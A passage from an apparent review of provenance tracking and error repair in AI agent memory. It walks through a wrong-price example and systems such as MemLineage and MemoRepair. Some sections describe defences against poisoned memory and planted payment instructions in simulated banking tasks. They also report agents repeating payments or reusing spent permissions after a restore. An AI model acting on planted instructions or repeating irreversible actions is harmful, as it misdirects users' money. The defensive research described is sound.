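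These methods all depend on knowing what each conclusion was based on. A reasoning program gives a truth maintenance system a justification for each conclusion, but a language model may read 40 pages and write one paragraph without reporting which sentences it used. An agent system therefore has to estimate these dependencies or record them in less detail.

### What to record when an agent writes

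*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory that keeps a detailed record for every entry. The left column of this table lists the record's main fields, and the right column applies them to the wrong price.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and content | Entry 41: "Pens cost 12 dollars per unit" |
| Writer | The purchasing agent |
| Checksum of the source | Identifies the version of the quote |
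| Checksum of the context | Identifies the text in the agent's window |
| Parents, each with a weight | Notes on the quote, 0.9; last year's order, 0.2 |
| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3 |
| Time and signature | When the agent wrote the entry, and proof that it did |

The checksums let someone confirm which quote the agent read, but nobody can reconstruct the quote from them, so the system also has to keep the original.

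Trust level 0 means trusted, and level 3 means the content came from outside, for example from a web page. Levels 1 and 2 are for entries derived from trusted and untrusted material. A new entry c inherits the worst level among the parents that influenced it enough:

trust(c) = max of trust(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w(p, c) is the estimated influence of parent p on c, between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold. Suppose an entry has a trusted parent with weight 0.9 and an outside parent with weight 0.4. The entry inherits level 3 if τ is 0.3, but gets level 0 if τ is 0.5, because then only the trusted parent counts. Raising the threshold therefore passes on fewer warnings.

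The simplest way to set the weights is to assign 1 to every entry the agent had just retrieved. This catches most real parents but also many entries that had no influence. Alternatively, a second model can judge how much each parent influenced the new entry, which takes an extra model call for every write. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose estimates fall from 0.9 to 0.22 over five successive rewrites. With τ at 0.3, the warning survived three rewrites but not five.

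An entry with no parent above the threshold gets level 0, so an entry whose origin has been lost looks as safe as one the user wrote. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that rely on a memory without parents. Ouyang and Hou conclude from their analysis that this setting would also block one of their four harmless workflows, which uses a reminder entered directly by the user.

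A parent can go missing from the record even when the agent hides nothing. By default, MemLineage treats the latest search results as the parents of the next entry. If the purchasing agent looks up the price, then looks up the delivery address and then writes the order, the automatic record would apparently list only the address as the order's parent.

Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage to stop attackers and tested it only against attacks, so their results don't measure how well it handles honest errors. In the attack tests, the bad material comes from a source that the system already distrusts. An honest error often starts in a trusted place, such as the agent's own reading of a genuine quote, so the system has no warning to pass on until somebody finds the mistake. The system can't simply change the entry's trust level then, because the signature covers it, but it could add a separate signed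 notice that points to the entry, as MemLineage already does for deletions.

The measured delay is small. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7 milliseconds, not counting any call to a second model.

### Twelve artifacts and one wrong price

A constructed example shows how the kind of link affects a cleanup. A fact sheet lists a supplier's pen price, delivery address, contact person and order deadline. The price is wrong and the rest is right. The system holds 12 other artifacts:

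- Six depend on the wrong price. Five of them, including the budget table and the draft order, name the price entry as a parent. The sixth is a note that reads "This supplier is too expensive for bulk orders" and has no recorded parent.
- Three are sound and use other lines of the sheet, such as the delivery address.
- Three are sound and have nothing to do with the sheet. Two of these are older than the sheet.

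Deleting or correcting the sheet leaves all six wrong artifacts in place. Following the links between individual entries leads to five of them but not to the note, which a text search for "12 dollars" would also miss.

The harness logs every file a step opens, which provides links between whole files. These links lead to the note because the step that wrote it had opened the fact sheet. They also flag the three uncorrupted artifacts that used other lines of the fact sheet, bringing the number of flagged artifacts to nine.

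Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong artifacts that the method flags.

| Method | Flagged | Wrong ones found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the sheet only | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Entry-level links | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |
| File-level links | 9 | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Restore a checkpoint from before the sheet | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
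| Discard everything | 12 | 6 | 50% | 100% |

Entry-level links leave one wrong artifact in use, while file-level links cause three unnecessary checks. File-level links are therefore better if missing a wrong artifact is worse than doing three extra checks. Restoring a checkpoint removes every wrong artifact but also discards four sound ones.

A system can also combine the two kinds of link. It takes all nine flagged artifacts out of use, repairs the five that entry-level links identify, and has a person or a model check the other four, including the note, against the corrected price.

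### Quarantine, invalidate, recompute

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe what a system should do once it has such links. In the price example, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Someone reports that the price is wrong and supplies the right one.
2. The system follows the links forward from the price and collects every artifact it can reach.
3. It takes all of them out of use before repairing any, so no step can read a wrong artifact in the meantime.
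4. It picks a repair for each. It can rerun a calculation, have a model rewrite a summary, or leave an artifact out if the necessary inputs are gone.
5. It carries out the repairs, starting with the artifacts that others depend on.
6. It puts a new version into use only if the version passes its checks and everything it depends on has been repaired.

Some repairs cost more than they are worth. For each artifact i, let w_i be the value of repairing it and c_i the cost, and let x_i be 1 if the system repairs it and 0 otherwise. The system chooses the repairs that maximise

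Σ (w_i − λ c_i) x_i

where λ sets how much cost matters. If artifact i needs artifact j, x_i can't exceed x_j. Suppose λ is 1, the budget table has a value of 1 and a cost of 2, and the draft order has a value of 5 and a cost of 1. The table alone isn't worth repairing, since 1 − 2 is negative. But the order needs the table, and repairing both gives −1 + 4 = 3, so the system repairs both. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

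Zhao and colleagues tested this on records of tool use (ToolBench) and on long tasks that depend on memory (MemoryArena). Six existing memory systems left 76.5% to 90.1% of the affected artifacts available after a correction. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design, because step 3 withdraws everything that came from the bad entry if every link is in the record.

After corrections, MemoRepair returned repaired versions of 45.1% of the potentially repairable artifacts on ToolBench and 33.1% on MemoryArena. Attempting every repair raised these figures only to 48.8% and 35.6%, so more than half of the potentially repairable artifacts still remained out of use. MemoRepair did 57% as much repair work as this exhaustive method on ToolBench and 76% as much on MemoryArena.

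When someone deleted an entry from MemoryArena without replacing it, MemoRepair returned only 5.1%, largely because many artifacts needed that entry as an input. Replacing a wrong price with the right one, if possible, is therefore better than just deleting it.

In step 6, a format check alone wrongly passed 88.6% of the new versions that should have failed, and a test of task performance alone wrongly passed 29.8%. Taking everything out of use first made the repair take about twice as long.

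These experiments don't show whether agents do better work after a repair. Instead of rerunning the tasks, Zhao and colleagues calculated task scores with a formula that deducts points for missing and outdated artifacts. Because the formula assumes that outdated artifacts do harm, the scores aren't evidence of that harm.

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems could answer correctly after a change that affected other stored facts. Six systems averaged 3% on questions about these knock-on changes, although they retrieved unchanged facts adequately. Better prompts and deeper searches didn't close the gap. An agent that kept its memory in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 closed part of it, at about 70 times the baseline cost.

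Few systems are designed for this kind of repair. In a survey of persistent state, Ding and colleagues found that 153 of 435 works address provenance, mostly through static logs. Such a log can show what happened, but a system can't necessarily use it to find everything that came from a bad entry. Only 27 works let a system roll back its state. Ding and colleagues also say that none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes, but they overlook the figures in MemoRepair, which they cite.

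### The effect of a few missing links

MemoRepair depends on a complete set of links. Zhao and colleagues removed links at random and measured how many affected artifacts stayed in use.

| Links missing | Affected artifacts still in use | 1 − (1 − p)^19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, assumes that each affected artifact is at the end of a single chain of 19 links, and that each link is missing with probability p. One missing link is enough for the artifact to be missed. The close match with the paper's results suggests why losing a small share of links causes so many artifacts to be missed, but 19 was chosen to fit those results, not measured. Artifacts with several routes back to the bad entry would be less likely to be missed.

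Real gaps would also be concentrated on artifacts like the note about the expensive supplier, rather than spread randomly, and these artifacts are the hardest to find by other means. A calculation has obvious inputs, but a model that writes a general remark after reading several files may not name any of them.

### Keeping the inputs

A system can recompute an artifact only if it still has the inputs. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with shopping sums. In one, a customer buys 7 notebooks at 4 dollars each and 9 pens at 2 dollars each, for a total of 46 dollars. A note wrongly gives the pen subtotal as 27 dollars, so the model calculates a total of 55 dollars. A new session then gets only a short memory of the first and a message that the pen subtotal is wrong.

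When the memory contained only the wrong total, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the right answer. When it contained the items and prices instead, they recovered it in 99% to 100% of trials. Adding filler text to the memory with only the wrong total didn't help, so the difference came from the memory's content, not its length.

Keeping the wrong total was also worse than keeping nothing. Llama and Grok always declined to answer when the memory was blank, but when it held the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Four of the eight models Kwon compared, all four from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined in both conditions.

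That caution depended on the response format. When Kwon required a numeric answer, as many tools do, and left no way to decline, each of the six models tested returned the old wrong total in 49% to 100% of trials. A purchasing tool that accepts "unknown" as a price would let an agent avoid giving a number after someone withdraws the old price.

The sums are a favourable case because a short list of inputs determines the answer exactly, which isn't true of a judgement drawn from a hundred pages. When Kwon used a single prompt to have a weak model write the memories, recovery fell to between 49% and 88%, though it reached 100% with a stronger model.

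### What the next reader gains from a record of origin

Provenance can also help before anyone has found a mistake. In one part of the experiment by Marsden and colleagues in a simulated mining settlement, a tribunal had to work out why mine walls had collapsed. The agents in this part followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model. In one version, a warning about a weak wall erased the previous reading. In the other, the warning included the reading it replaced, so the tribunal could see that a wall had weakened overnight and look for signs of sabotage.

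In 107 cases of actual sabotage, keeping the old reading raised correct verdicts from 35 to 75. False accusations fell from 44 to 4, and unexplained cases stayed at 28. Most of the improvement came from five of the ten new simulated camps.

When the researchers deleted this history from half or more of the warnings, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 in 102 cases. The tribunal still reached just as many verdicts, and its evidence looked better on one routine check. As with other silent errors, a team that monitored only the verdicts would have missed the problem.

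Quarantining doubtful entries can prevent false conclusions, but it can also hide evidence that would settle a question. In a related test with no physical evidence of sabotage, the tribunal blamed the wrong cause in 60 of 102 cases when it could consult the agents' stored beliefs, and left all 102 unexplained when it could not. When the researchers added an eyewitness, the beliefs contained useful evidence, and the tribunal reached 16 more correct verdicts in 107 cases with access to them than without.

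Naming the owner of a login in the shared password store helped language models because the agent could compare the name with the person it was working for. A source note on a wrong price, such as "Read from the supplier's quote", doesn't give the reader anything similar to compare.

MemLineage lets the agent read a suspect entry, but a separate check decides whether the entry may justify a sensitive action, so the system doesn't rely on the agent to heed a label. In six simulated banking tasks with planted payment instructions, refusing all suspect payments stopped the attack, but the agent completed only two tasks. It completed four when the system could replace a suspect recipient or amount with the value from a trusted bill. An honest mistake would leave the same problem as an attack, because the system would still need the correct payment details after blocking the wrong ones.

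### A true record of a false entry

The record for the wrong pen price can be accurate in every field. The purchasing agent wrote the entry at the stated time, after misreading a genuine quote. The record alone doesn't show the mistake, but a person who doubts the price can use it to find the quote and check the price against it.

The source check on summaries has the same limit. Provenance was the most direct control in 20 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly against invented claims.

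*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents, separates what influenced a result from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. An artifact can depend on a wrong entry and still be right. Suppose the agent used the wrong price to decide which supplier to call, and the supplier then confirmed the delivery date by phone. The wrong price led to the note about the date, but the phone call supports what the note says.

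A cleanup needs links of influence to identify everything that might be wrong, and links of support to show what can return to use unchanged. MemoRepair withdraws artifacts that the bad entry influenced, whereas Doyle's system keeps any belief that still has a valid justification. Withdrawing by influence first and then looking for independent support would be safer, but it requires a record of that support. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from source to final result.

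### How rewriting blurs the links

If the system counts everything in the agent's window as a parent of a compaction summary, every later artifact that uses the summary also depends on everything in that window. After a few rounds, tracing a single wrong entry flags nearly everything. In the 12-artifact example, precision would fall towards 50%, which is what discarding everything would give.

If the system instead records only the parents that a model names, it can lose track of the wrong entry altogether. Ding and colleagues note that a repair system like MemoRepair needs a record of which entries came from which, and that lossy summaries may already have destroyed this record. Splitting a summary into separate entries, each with its own parents, would preserve more detail, but the compressor would still have to name those parents correctly.

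To stop a deleted lesson from coming back through error reproduction, lessons and task records have to link to each other. Each lesson would list the task records it came from, and each task record would list the lessons the agent had read.

### Orders and emails outside the system

If the agent has already sent an order based on the wrong price, restoring the files erases its record of the order but does not cancel the order. The agent may then see that it needs pens and order them again.

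Ding and colleagues describe how an agent can repeat a payment after a restore. The agent writes its requests anew, and if the wording or details differ slightly, the outside service treats the repeated payment as a new one. A restored agent can also reuse a permission that it had already used up. The researchers suggest recording every irreversible action outside the state that the system restores, and giving the agent the stored result instead of repeating the action.

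Such a record worked in Marsden and colleagues' simulated settlement. In three runs, the researchers stopped the agents mid-task and restarted them as fresh sessions. The agents recovered their duties from the settlement's ledger, and no job was counted twice, because the ledger tied each completed job to the material it had used. But that ledger controlled everything in the simulated world, whereas a real supplier keeps its own records and can recognise a repeated order only if both copies carry the same order number.

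The links can still help after an order has been placed. If the system records outside actions as descendants of the entries they were based on, a person who corrects the price also gets a list of the orders and emails that relied on it. They can then cancel an order that hasn't shipped, or write to the people who received the wrong figure.
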